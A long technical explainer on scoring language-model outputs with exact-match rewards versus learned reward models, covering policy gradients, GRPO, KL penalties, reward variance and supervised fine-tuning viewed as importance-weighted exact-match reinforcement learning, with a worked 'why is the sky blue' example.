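# Exact-match rewards and learned reward models: scoring language-model outputs against a human-chosen best answer

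## One prompt, several answers, one marked best

Exact-match rewards and learned reward models are two ways to turn a person's choice of the best answer into a number for training a language model. In its simplest form, an exact-match reward is 1 if the output is identical to the chosen answer and 0 otherwise. A learned reward model is a second model that developers train on many such choices to score any answer, including answers nobody has read. Developers use both methods in post-training, the stage in which they take a model that can already predict text and make it useful for particular work, such as answering questions.

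The example used from here on is invented. The prompt is "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a six-year-old." A language model writes four answers, and a person reads them all and marks one, A, as the best.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| A (best) | Sunlight has all the rainbow colours mixed together. The air bounces blue light around more than red or yellow, so blue reaches your eyes from every part of the sky. |
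| B | Air molecules scatter light in inverse proportion to the fourth power of its wavelength, so short wavelengths dominate the diffuse sky. |
| C | Blue light bounces off the air more than red light does. |
| D | What a great question! People have wondered about the sky for thousands of years. |

B is correct, but few six-year-olds would follow it. C is also correct, and a reasonable person might have preferred it for being short. D doesn't answer the question. The record holds the prompt, the four texts (the candidate set) and the letter A, but none of these remarks. The text of A is the chosen answer, written y\*.

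### The policy and the reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For a prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible outputs y. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring what it does, such a distribution over actions is called a policy, written π(y|x). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes work at OpenAI that set up the problem this way, using a version of GPT-2. An action can be a single token, but the sky example treats the entire answer as one action, as do many implementations (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online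 textbook on post-training).

The reward r(x, y) is the number a training system assigns to output y for prompt x. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward over the prompts in the dataset and the outputs the policy produces. The reward is the only information the training step receives about how good an answer is, so two outputs to the same prompt with the same reward count as equally good in training, even if a reader would prefer one of them.

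### One step of training

Policy-gradient methods are the usual way to raise the average reward. The system samples some outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that outputs above the average become more probable and outputs below it become less probable. For one output the adjustment is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

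Here θ is the model's weights and b is the average reward on that prompt. The gradient term on the right is the direction of weight change that makes y more likely. The bracketed term, called the advantage, sets how far to move the weights and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

Suppose that during training the policy gives two answers to the sky prompt, E and F, which nobody has labelled. E is a good paraphrase of A, while F reads just as well but is false.

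| Output | Text | Whole-text match | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Light from the sun is really every rainbow colour at once. Air knocks the blue part about much more than the red or yellow parts, so you see blue wherever you look up. | 0 | 2 |
| F | The sky is a bit like a giant mirror. The sea is blue, and the air shines that blue back down to us, so the whole sky looks blue too. | 0 | −1 |

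Neither text is identical to A, so whole-text match gives both 0. The average is 0, both advantages are 0, and the weights don't change. The scores in the last column are made-up examples of what a learned reward model could produce. Their average is 0.5, so E has an advantage of +1.5 and F has one of −1.5, and the step makes E more probable and F less probable.

A learned reward model is not guaranteed to score E above F. None of the answers A to D contains a falsehood, so this label provides no evidence against F. A low score for F would have to come from people's choices on other prompts, or from what the reward model learned about light and seas before it was trained on human choices. If the labelers mostly preferred warm, simple prose, F could easily score as high as E or higher.

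Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in Ziegler and colleagues' work, trains an additional model to predict the average b. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't need that model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and estimates the advantages directly from them, as *DéjàQ* (2026) explains. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a small open model from the chip company NVIDIA, each training step uses 128 prompts with 16 outputs each. If every output in a group has the same reward, the group doesn't change the model, as happened with E and F under whole-text match. Some developers discard such groups and sample others to refill the batch, which Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, lists among the common recipes for reasoning models.

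Many systems also subtract a cost for drifting away from the model that training started with. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the plain reward with

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where ρ is the starting model and β sets the price. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. An output that the policy has made much more likely than it was at the start pays for the difference. The penalty keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model's scores mean something, and it discourages the policy from settling on a handful of outputs. In some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments it had another job: people judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty was there to keep the text coherent and on topic.

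Lambert reports that developers training on single-turn mathematics usually set β to 0, removing the penalty, because checkable rewards are harder to over-optimise, but that developers are now bringing the penalty back for long tasks where the model acts as an agent. Some recent agent training still omits it, including the runs on software and tool-use tasks in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, set β to 0 even when a learned reward model supplied the score, though each run lasted only 60 iterations.

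### What a person can be asked for

Marking the best of four is one of several things a developer can request from a person. On the sky prompt the main forms of label would look like this:

| Form of label | What the person supplies |
|---|---|
| Written demonstration | Their own answer for the six-year-old |
| Single pick | "A" |
| Pair | "A is better than C" |
| Ranking | "A, then C, then B, then D" |
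| Rating | "A gets 6 out of 7, C gets 5, B gets 3, D gets 1" |

One project can use several kinds of human feedback. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and rankings for 33,000, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7 when evaluating the finished models. Each ranking covered between four and nine outputs. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one reading of the prompt yields six comparisons with four answers and thirty-six with nine. Unlike rankings and ratings, a demonstration has no candidate set, and its text may be something the model would hardly ever have written.

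Ratings are hard to give consistently, although they seem to carry the most information because they show how much better one answer is than another. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for absolute numbers early on, but found that people could not make fine distinctions reliably. In synthetic tests, they found that comparisons were almost as useful. They settled on asking people to pick the best of four answers, partly because someone who has already read a long prompt can judge two more answers with little extra effort. Even when ratings exist, the most common practice, according to Lambert in *Reward Modeling*, is to reduce them to a chosen and a rejected answer, which discards the size of the difference.

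For each prompt, Ziegler and colleagues stored all four candidates and the index of the winner. Whole-text match uses only the prompt and the winning text, while a learned reward model fits its scores to the contrast between the winner and the other three candidates.

People also often disagree about which answer is best, though a stored index records only one choice. When the researchers picked the best of four answers on two of the tasks, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers less often, 38% of the time for positive sentiment and 46% for summaries. Ouyang and colleagues used screened labellers, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second reader of the sky answers might well have marked C as best, and whole-text match would then reward only that sentence.

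### Three things called exact match

The phrase "exact match" covers three different comparisons, and a good result with one of them is no evidence for the others.

In whole-text match, the reward 1[y = y\*] is 1 if the entire output y is identical to the chosen answer y\*, and 0 otherwise. An output that differs from y\* by a single comma gets 0.

Final-answer match extracts a short answer from the output and compares it with a stored reference answer. Yin and colleagues write it as 1[ans(y) ≡ a(x)], where a(x) is the reference and ≡ allows for different ways of writing the same answer. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and any output from which the program extracts 77 earns 1, regardless of the length or wording of the working. The program or model that makes the comparison is called a verifier. "EM" in a benchmark table often means final-answer match,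 as in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which uses the label for scores on sets of mathematics problems such as GSM8K and MATH. The sky prompt has no single short answer to extract, so a developer who wanted to use final-answer match would have to ask a different question.

When the model being trained is itself a judge, it can be rewarded for picking the same answer as the person did. *J1* (2025) shows a language model a question and two responses, lets it reason, and gives it a reward of 1 if its verdict names the better response and 0 otherwise. A stricter version gives the 1 only if the verdict is right in both orders of presentation, so the model gets no reward for simply favouring whichever response comes first. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) applies the same 1-or-0 rule to the label the judge writes at a fixed place in its output. The rule was still current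 in September 2026, when *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) started from it but objected that it wastes any explanation the person gave along with the choice.

On the sky prompt, a judge that reads answers A to D and writes "A" gets a reward of 1. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so even an untrained judge gets some rewards to learn from. A policy that has to write the text of A word for word is very unlikely to do so by chance. Exact match suits the judge's task because the human label is itself a short answer, a single letter.

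A judge rewarded for agreeing with the human pick can also become a learned reward model, because once trained it can score other models' answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* does this with a softer rule than exact match. Its judge reads two responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a comparative score from 1 to 6, and loses reward in proportion to how far its scores are from the reference scores. NVIDIA then used the trained judge to score groups of 16 answers from the model it was building. Someone who reports success with "exact match against human preferences" may therefore be describing how they built a learned reward model.

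### Where the two rewards appear in 2026

Large training pipelines now use both checkable and learned rewards, mostly on different prompts. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, and a second stage covers software engineering. A third uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learned reward model supplies the score, to improve how the model interacts with people. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) trains more than ten specialist models and merges their skills into one. Its chat specialist learns from a reward model that reasons before it scores, and its coding specialists learn from hidden tests. DeepSeek keeps simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it has dropped the reward model that outputs a bare number, and the model in training also judges outputs,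 guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) counts rubrics as a third family of reward alongside human feedback and verification. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises making tasks checkable wherever possible and leaving learned rewards for things like open-ended helpfulness. These choices affect a great deal of computing, since reinforcement learning on balance now uses more of it than pre-training does, according to Lambert (2026) in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. In these pipelines, a "match" means a correct final number, a passed test or a database left in the right state, while a learned judge of some kind scores free text.

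Results from Yin and colleagues give some support to this division of labour, at least for small models. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in separate runs of 5,000 prompts each. Training with final-answer match on mathematics prompts raised its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 71.6% to 79.8%, and training with a learned reward model on chat prompts raised it to 79.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, the run with the learned reward model scored 61.2%, against 29.9% for final-answer match. Part of that gap came from the prompts, since it shrank to 47.8% against 35.1% when both runs used the same questions from many school and university subjects. Another language model judged the open-ended answers, so some of the lead may reflect agreement between that model and the reward model.

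## What an exact-match reward teaches when the answer is free text

Under whole-text match, the paraphrase E and the falsehood F both scored 0, and the weights did not change. The same happens with nearly every output a policy writes for an open question, and a short calculation gives the fraction.

### The gradient

To get the average reward on one prompt, weight the reward of each possible output by its probability and add up. Only one term survives:

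$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\mathbf 1[y=y^*]=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

The average reward is therefore the probability, p for short, that the policy writes the chosen answer word for word. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, use the same identity for models that reason before they answer. Since the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, the gradient is

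$$\nabla_\theta J=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

The first factor, p, sets the size of the step. The second factor is the weight change that makes y\* more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer moves the weights in the same direction, so dividing out p would turn exact-match training into supervised fine-tuning.

For a long answer p is tiny, because it is a product with one factor per token. If the tokens of y\* have a (geometric) mean probability q and there are T of them, then p = q^T. The log-gradient is a sum of T terms, so it grows at most in proportion to T as long as each term stays bounded, while q^T shrinks exponentially. The product of the two goes to zero quickly. With q = 0.8:

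| Length of chosen answer | Chance of an exact match | Samples per match, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 33% | 3 |
| 20 tokens | 1.2% | 87 |
| 35 tokens | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| 50 tokens | 0.0014% | 70,000 |
| 200 tokens | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

Answer A in the sky example has 30 words, or roughly 35 tokens with punctuation, which is short for a chatbot answer.

A per-token probability of 0.8 is high for reference answers from an outside source. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the mean token probability, on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with mostly long answers. Two models of about 3 billion parameters had perplexities near 4 before training, or about 0.25 per token. Supervised fine-tuning on such answers lowered the perplexities to about 2.5, or 0.4 per token. At 0.4, a 50-token answer is about as improbable as the 200-token answer in the table.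 A policy tends to give its own samples a higher probability, so 0.8 may be about right for A, which was one of them. With either figure, the conclusion is the same for answers of a paragraph or more.

A real system estimates the gradient from samples, and exact matches would be rare among them. If each batch had 2,048 outputs, as for Nemotron 3 Nano, and every prompt had a 50-token chosen answer, training would produce about one match every 34 steps. With 200-token answers, it would effectively never produce one.

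A very small probability p of the reference answer is enough to stop learning, even without sampling noise. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used p itself as the reward (a likelihood reward), which equals the exact-match reward on average but doesn't require the model to sample the reference answer. On mathematics problems with short answers, this raised a Llama model's success rate from 17% to 44%. On written proofs, it left the same model's perplexity on the reference proofs unchanged at 3.62.

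### Groups without a signal

With a 0-or-1 reward, a GRPO group of G outputs carries a signal only if it holds at least one hit and at least one miss. If each output is a hit with probability p, independently of the rest, all G are hits with probability p^G and all G are misses with probability (1 − p)^G. That leaves

$$P(\text{signal})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of a hit, p | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 16 with a signal |
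|---|---|---|
| 0.0014% (50 tokens at 0.8) | 0.011% | 0.023% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the same probability and uses it to calculate the success rate at which most groups give no gradient. For groups of 8, that rate is about 8%. In the paper's own training runs, which rewarded correct answers, the share of groups giving no gradient peaked at 85%.

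*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) reports a success rate at the low end of this table, even with a far easier target than whole-text match. The policy was a base model with 1 billion parameters, rewarded for matching the final answer to grade-school word problems. With no worked examples in the prompt, its success rate was 0.08%, so only about 40 of a planned 6,400 groups would have had any signal. Adding three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which the formula predicts a signal in 80% of groups. Probably no prompt could do the same for A unless it contained A.

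Hou also trained the model with only the question as the prompt. At the start, 0.23% of its outputs were correct, or about 0.6 of the 256 in each step. Two runs that differed only in their random seed reached 8.9% and 1.3% after 80 steps. When correct outputs are this rare, what the model learns depends on the few it happens to produce.

The formula also slightly overestimates the share of mixed groups when it is applied to an average success rate. Because the curve bends downwards, prompts of varying difficulty produce fewer mixed groups than prompts that all have the average success rate. Hou's main runs began with success rates of 21% and 23%, for which the formula gives 85% or more, but only 72% and 44% of the outputs in their first batches belonged to usable groups. Some of that gap could be due to chance, as each batch held only 32 groups.

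What happens in the rare group that does contain A? *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with k hits among G outputs, the update has the size

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

multiplied by a direction that runs from the misses towards the hits. For one hit in 8 the coefficient is 0.33, against a maximum of 0.5 for an even split. The step is large. A gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven outputs get −0.38 each. If E and F are among the seven, the update pushes both down equally hard. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does enlarge these rare steps, but averaged over all groups, for small p, the gain over p∇log π is only a factor of about √(G − 1), or 2.6 for groups of 8. It can't make up for a p of one in 70,000.

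A KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on groups whose answers all get the same reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this point about a safety-training run in which the model learned nothing from GRPO with 30 prompts and began to learn with 1,000. The paper attributes the failure to groups with identical rewards, though it did not count them. So when long answers are scored by whole-text match, the only regular force on the weights is the KL penalty, which pulls them back towards the starting model.

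Discarding groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and sampling new ones, helps when such groups are only a small fraction of the total. With a 50-token answer and groups of 8, a system would discard close to 9,000 groups for each one it kept.

Scoring every miss as −1, to give misses some weight, changes nothing when the baseline is a group average, because the average falls too. Without a baseline, it does harm. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, and it averaged 24.2% on three benchmarks. When they dropped the prompts whose outputs were all right or all wrong, the average rose to 28.5%, about the same as GRPO's 28.4%. In their ablation, most of the benefit came from dropping the all-wrong prompts, and normalising the rewards added little.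 When the whole text must match, practically every prompt is all-wrong, so a policy trained with these rewards and no baseline would mostly learn to avoid whatever it had just written.

### Reward variance and slow training

The shortage of signal is an example of a more general problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the maximum speed of policy-gradient training depends on reward variance, which is how much the reward differs between outputs the policy is likely to write.

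Their main theorem covers any language model that picks tokens through a softmax, the usual function for turning a network's scores into probabilities. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitesimally small steps, with or without a KL penalty. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, and let t be the training time needed to raise the average of some reward on some prompt by an amount γ. Then

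$$t\;\ge\;\frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{V^{1/3}}$$

where L is the maximum output length, β is the price of the KL penalty (with none, the second term in the braces is 1), and J is the largest sensitivity of the network's token scores to its weights during that time. The reward whose increase is being timed need not be the one used for training. It can be the true quality of the answers, so a training reward with low variance holds back true quality as well.

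Low variance was already known to make the gradient small. Razin and colleagues prove that it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the objective is flat around the starting point and the gradient can't recover quickly once training starts. A network could in theory escape this flat region if its sensitivity J grew a great deal during training, but their experiments gave no sign of this.

The bound contains no term for accuracy, which here means the share of output pairs that a reward puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, so a reward could order every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write.

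To test this they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and let an existing reward model play the part of the true human preference. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and constructed a further reward by taking the true one and squeezing its scores together without changing their order. Some of the rewards compare as follows, with all of them normalised to one scale:

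| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66% |
| Reward model trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. Across the rewards tested, variance correlated at 0.98 with the first-pass gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28 with the gain in true quality.

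I would not read much into that negative sign, because there were only a handful of rewards and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, since true quality levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and could fall. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the early gain in true quality better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

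Razin and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, but they did not train with exact match, so applying their theorem to it is an inference. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), a formula Mroueh (2025) gives for GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The variance peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. For the 50-token answer it is 0.000014, which makes the lower bound on training time 26 times its value at the peak, other things equal. For the 200-token answer, the bound is 1.8 million times its value at the peak. Actual training times could be much longer than these bounds.

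One of their other proofs supports the inference. It uses a reward that is high for one good output and equally low for all others, which is effectively whole-text match. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every output. Training is fast if the starting policy already gives the favoured output a reasonable probability. Otherwise, the time needed to improve true quality grows at least in proportion to 1/√p.

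Raising the reward for a match from 1 to 1,000 would multiply the reward variance by a million, but it wouldn't produce any more matches. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling the reward amplifies the noise in a sampled gradient along with the signal, and scaling did not change their results in preliminary experiments. In GRPO, the scale cancels because the method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

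### Where a perfect optimiser would end up

Suppose training could overcome these problems and find the best possible policy. Without a KL penalty, that policy would write A word for word every time, because no other text earns a reward.

With a KL penalty the best policy is a compromise. Write ρ for the starting model, as before, and define a new distribution by reweighting ρ:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

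Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that this is the optimum. Putting the definition into the penalised objective and rearranging yields

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and the last divergence is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the only best policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

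For exact match, the exponential factor is e^(1/β) for the chosen answer and 1 for everything else. If p is now the probability of y\* under the starting model, Z is 1 − p + p·e^(1/β), and

$$\pi_\beta(y^*\mid x)=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

For the 50-token answer with p = 0.000014, setting β to 0.1 makes e^(1/β) about 22,000, which raises the chosen answer from about one output in 70,000 to 24% of all outputs. This share is extremely sensitive to β, falling to 0.2% at β = 0.2 and rising above 99.9% at β = 0.05. A 50% share would require a β of about 0.09 for the 50-token answer and 0.022 for the 200-token one, so no single setting suits a dataset with answers of different lengths. Dymetman makes the same criticism of binary rewards in general, and proposes that developers choose the success rate they want and calculate β from it.

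Training multiplies the probability of every other answer by the same factor, 1/Z, so their relative odds don't change. In this example 1/Z is 0.76, so the good paraphrase E and the falsehood F each lose 24% of their probability. A learned reward model with the invented scores from the sky example, 2 for E and −1 for F, would multiply the odds of E against F by e³, about 20, even at the much heavier penalty of β = 1.

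GRPO has a somewhat different optimum because it divides the reward by its standard deviation. Mroueh shows that this changes 1/β in the exponent to 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero. When p is tiny, the exponent becomes far larger, and in the example an ideal GRPO step would raise the chosen answer's probability to practically 100%. But this calculation uses the true standard deviation, while a real system estimates it from the group, where it is almost always zero. The probabilities of all the misses are still multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between E and F don't change here either.

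Actual training would differ from these optima for two reasons. Starting from the 50-token p, training would hardly ever sample the text it is supposed to make common, so it is unlikely to get near 24%. A neural network also can't adjust the probability of one text in isolation. If an update did make A more likely, it would probably do the same for other simple sentences about rainbow colours and bouncing light, which would favour E. It might favour F too, since F has the same childlike style. Any such preference would come from how the network generalises, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

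A toy model in Dymetman's paper shows that a network's limits can strongly affect the policy it learns. Of the model's 27 possible outputs, 9 earn the reward, and the ideal policy would keep the relative odds of all 9. The model was too simple to represent that policy, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% of its probability on a single output, because writing the same thing every time is easy to learn. With whole-text match, the reward itself favours concentrating probability on one text.

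### Reliable ones, nearly empty zeros

A reward of 1 from exact match is trustworthy, even though people often call the method a crude proxy for quality. It goes only to a text that a person read and preferred to three others. The label itself can be questionable, but the matching step adds no further false positives.

The zeros are another matter. Suppose that 30% of what the policy writes for the sky prompt is good, by whatever standard the developer has in mind, and that the chosen answer is among the good ones. The chance that an output is good, given that it scored 0, is

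$$P(\text{good}\mid r=0)=\frac{0.3-p}{1-p}$$

For a 50-token answer this comes to 29.999%. The developer would have estimated 30% before seeing the score. The reward marks about one in 21,000 good outputs as correct, and the rest are false negatives.

Some errors in a reward do less damage. Hou flipped the mathematics verifier's verdict at random 10% of the time, and the two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain that a correct verifier produced. Random flips shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers but preserve its sign, and GRPO's normalisation largely undoes the shrinkage. When Hou instead rewarded any output in the right format, whatever its answer, the runs kept only 30% and 16%. The errors of whole-text match are systematic too, because every good answer except A scores 0 every time, and sampling more outputs never averages that away.

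## Supervised fine-tuning as a corrected exact-match reward

A developer who has the text of A can use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to raise its log-probability directly, without waiting for the policy to sample it. SFT steps therefore lack the factor p that makes exact-match steps vanish. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats SFT as reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward plus a correction.

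### The identity

Start with the SFT gradient on one prompt. It involves a single text, so it equals a sum over all possible texts in which an indicator removes every term but one:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y \mathbf 1[y=y^*]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Multiply and divide each term by π(y|x):

$$=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\left\{\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1[y=y^*]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right\}$$

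A sum weighted by π is an average over the policy's own outputs, so

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1[y=y^*]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is a policy gradient with the reward 1[y = y\*] and the weight 1/π(y|x). Statisticians call this weight an importance weight because it converts an average over one distribution (the policy's outputs) into an average over another (the single stored answer).

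For the 50-token answer with p = 0.000014, about one sample in 70,000 would match, and the weight would multiply its reward by about 70,000. On average, the low match rate and the large weight cancel, so the signal no longer vanishes. A system that actually sampled would still get no reward for a long time and then make one enormous update. SFT avoids this because it reads y\* from the dataset and never samples. Wu and colleagues say that the reinforcement-learning description serves "solely as a theoretical lens".

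### What the weight does to the updates

The weight changes how much each prompt influences training. If the chosen answer to one prompt has probability 0.5 and the chosen answer to another has probability 0.000014, exact match weights the first answer's log-probability gradient more than 35,000 times as heavily as the second's, while SFT gives both a weight of 1.

Wu and colleagues blame the weight 1/π for SFT's weaknesses. They argue that when the policy gives an answer a low probability, this weight becomes huge, the updates become too large and unstable, and the model overfits to rare texts.

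SFT's updates are very large compared with those from exact match, but they have a limit. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) work out the gradient at the network's output in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. If the policy assigns probability q to the correct next token, SFT pushes up that token's score with strength 1 − q, which can't exceed 1. The factor 1/q is large for an unlikely token, but the gradient of q is small in the same proportion and offsets it. SFT still pushes hardest on the tokens to which the policy gave the lowest probability.

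Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, saw volatile training when they removed their limit on the weight. Their method also trains on answers from a stronger model and from the policy itself, so the result doesn't transfer directly to ordinary SFT.

### A floor under the exact-match reward

A second result relates SFT to exact match through an inequality. Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that SFT maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective when rewards are sparse. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) give a proof for a whole dataset in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, and the proof for a single prompt is short.

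Let c be the probability that the source of the demonstrations would write y\* for this prompt. For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Put u = p/c and multiply by c:

$$p\;\ge\;c\,\log p\;+\;c\,(1-\log c)$$

The left side is the average exact-match reward. On the right side, only log p depends on the policy. SFT raises log p, so it raises a lower bound on the exact-match reward.

The proof assumes that the reward is 0 or 1 and that the demonstrations come from a fixed distribution. Zhu and colleagues also assume that this distribution gives nonzero probability to every text the policy can write. With a 0-or-1 reward, the distribution only needs to cover the rewarded texts, because the others add nothing to either side.

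The floor equals the true value only when p = c. The policy wrote A, so for A, p and c are equal at the start. Once training has raised p to 10c, the floor is only 3.3c. If the source would always write the same text, c is 1 and the floor is 1 + log p, which for the 50-token answer is −10.2. This floor stays negative until p passes 37%, and a negative floor gives no information because probabilities are never negative. The bound shows that SFT is a legitimate way to pursue an exact match, but for long answers it guarantees almost nothing about the result.

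Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance-weighted SFT, which gives more weight to demonstrations to which the policy now assigns higher probability than a reference model does. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead clips updates, as PPO does, to limit how far the policy drifts.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Multiplying by π for the whole answer, the obvious fix for the 1/π factor, cancels the correction and restores the plain exact-match gradient, with its tiny factor p. Wu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and its average score went from 15.92% to 15.75%. The model learned nothing useful, as expected from the arithmetic for long answers.

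Their actual method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), applies the repair to each token separately:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DFT}}=-\sum_{t}\mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid y^*_{<t},x)\big]\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid y^*_{<t},x)$$

The operator sg (stop-gradient) makes the training software treat the probability in brackets as a constant. The gradient of each term is then the gradient of −π(y\*ₜ | y\*₍<t₎, x). DFT therefore raises the average number of next tokens that the policy predicts correctly, given the true text before each one. In effect, it applies an exact-match reward to one token at a time, and single tokens are short enough to match.

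The push on the correct token's score becomes q(1 − q) instead of 1 − q:

| Probability of the correct token, q | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT hardly changes the treatment of familiar tokens and nearly ignores unfamiliar ones.

For the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT collection, in batches of 256. They tested on five sets of mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each problem at temperature 1.0 and averaging the accuracy. SFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.92% to 18.01%, and DFT raised it to 31.58%. DFT also beat SFT on the four other models tested, though the weakest, LLaMA-3.2-3B, scored only 4.65% with DFT and 3.24% with SFT. Importance-weighted SFT scored close to DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 30.28%, and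 beat it on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 39.60% to 37.15%.

A smaller experiment is closer to the case of a marked best answer. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI models, and trained only on the top-rated answer to each. On HumanEval, a programming test, a 7-billion-parameter coding model's score fell from 62.2% to 54.9% with SFT and rose to 67.7% with DFT. They didn't report how well the models wrote ordinary prose.

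### Replications and reversals

Other groups have reproduced the gains in mathematics, but the ranking changes with the task:

| Task and model | Source | Start | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Wu and colleagues | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Li, Qiu and colleagues | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 examples | Zhu and colleagues | 12.61 | 16.73 | 27.77 |
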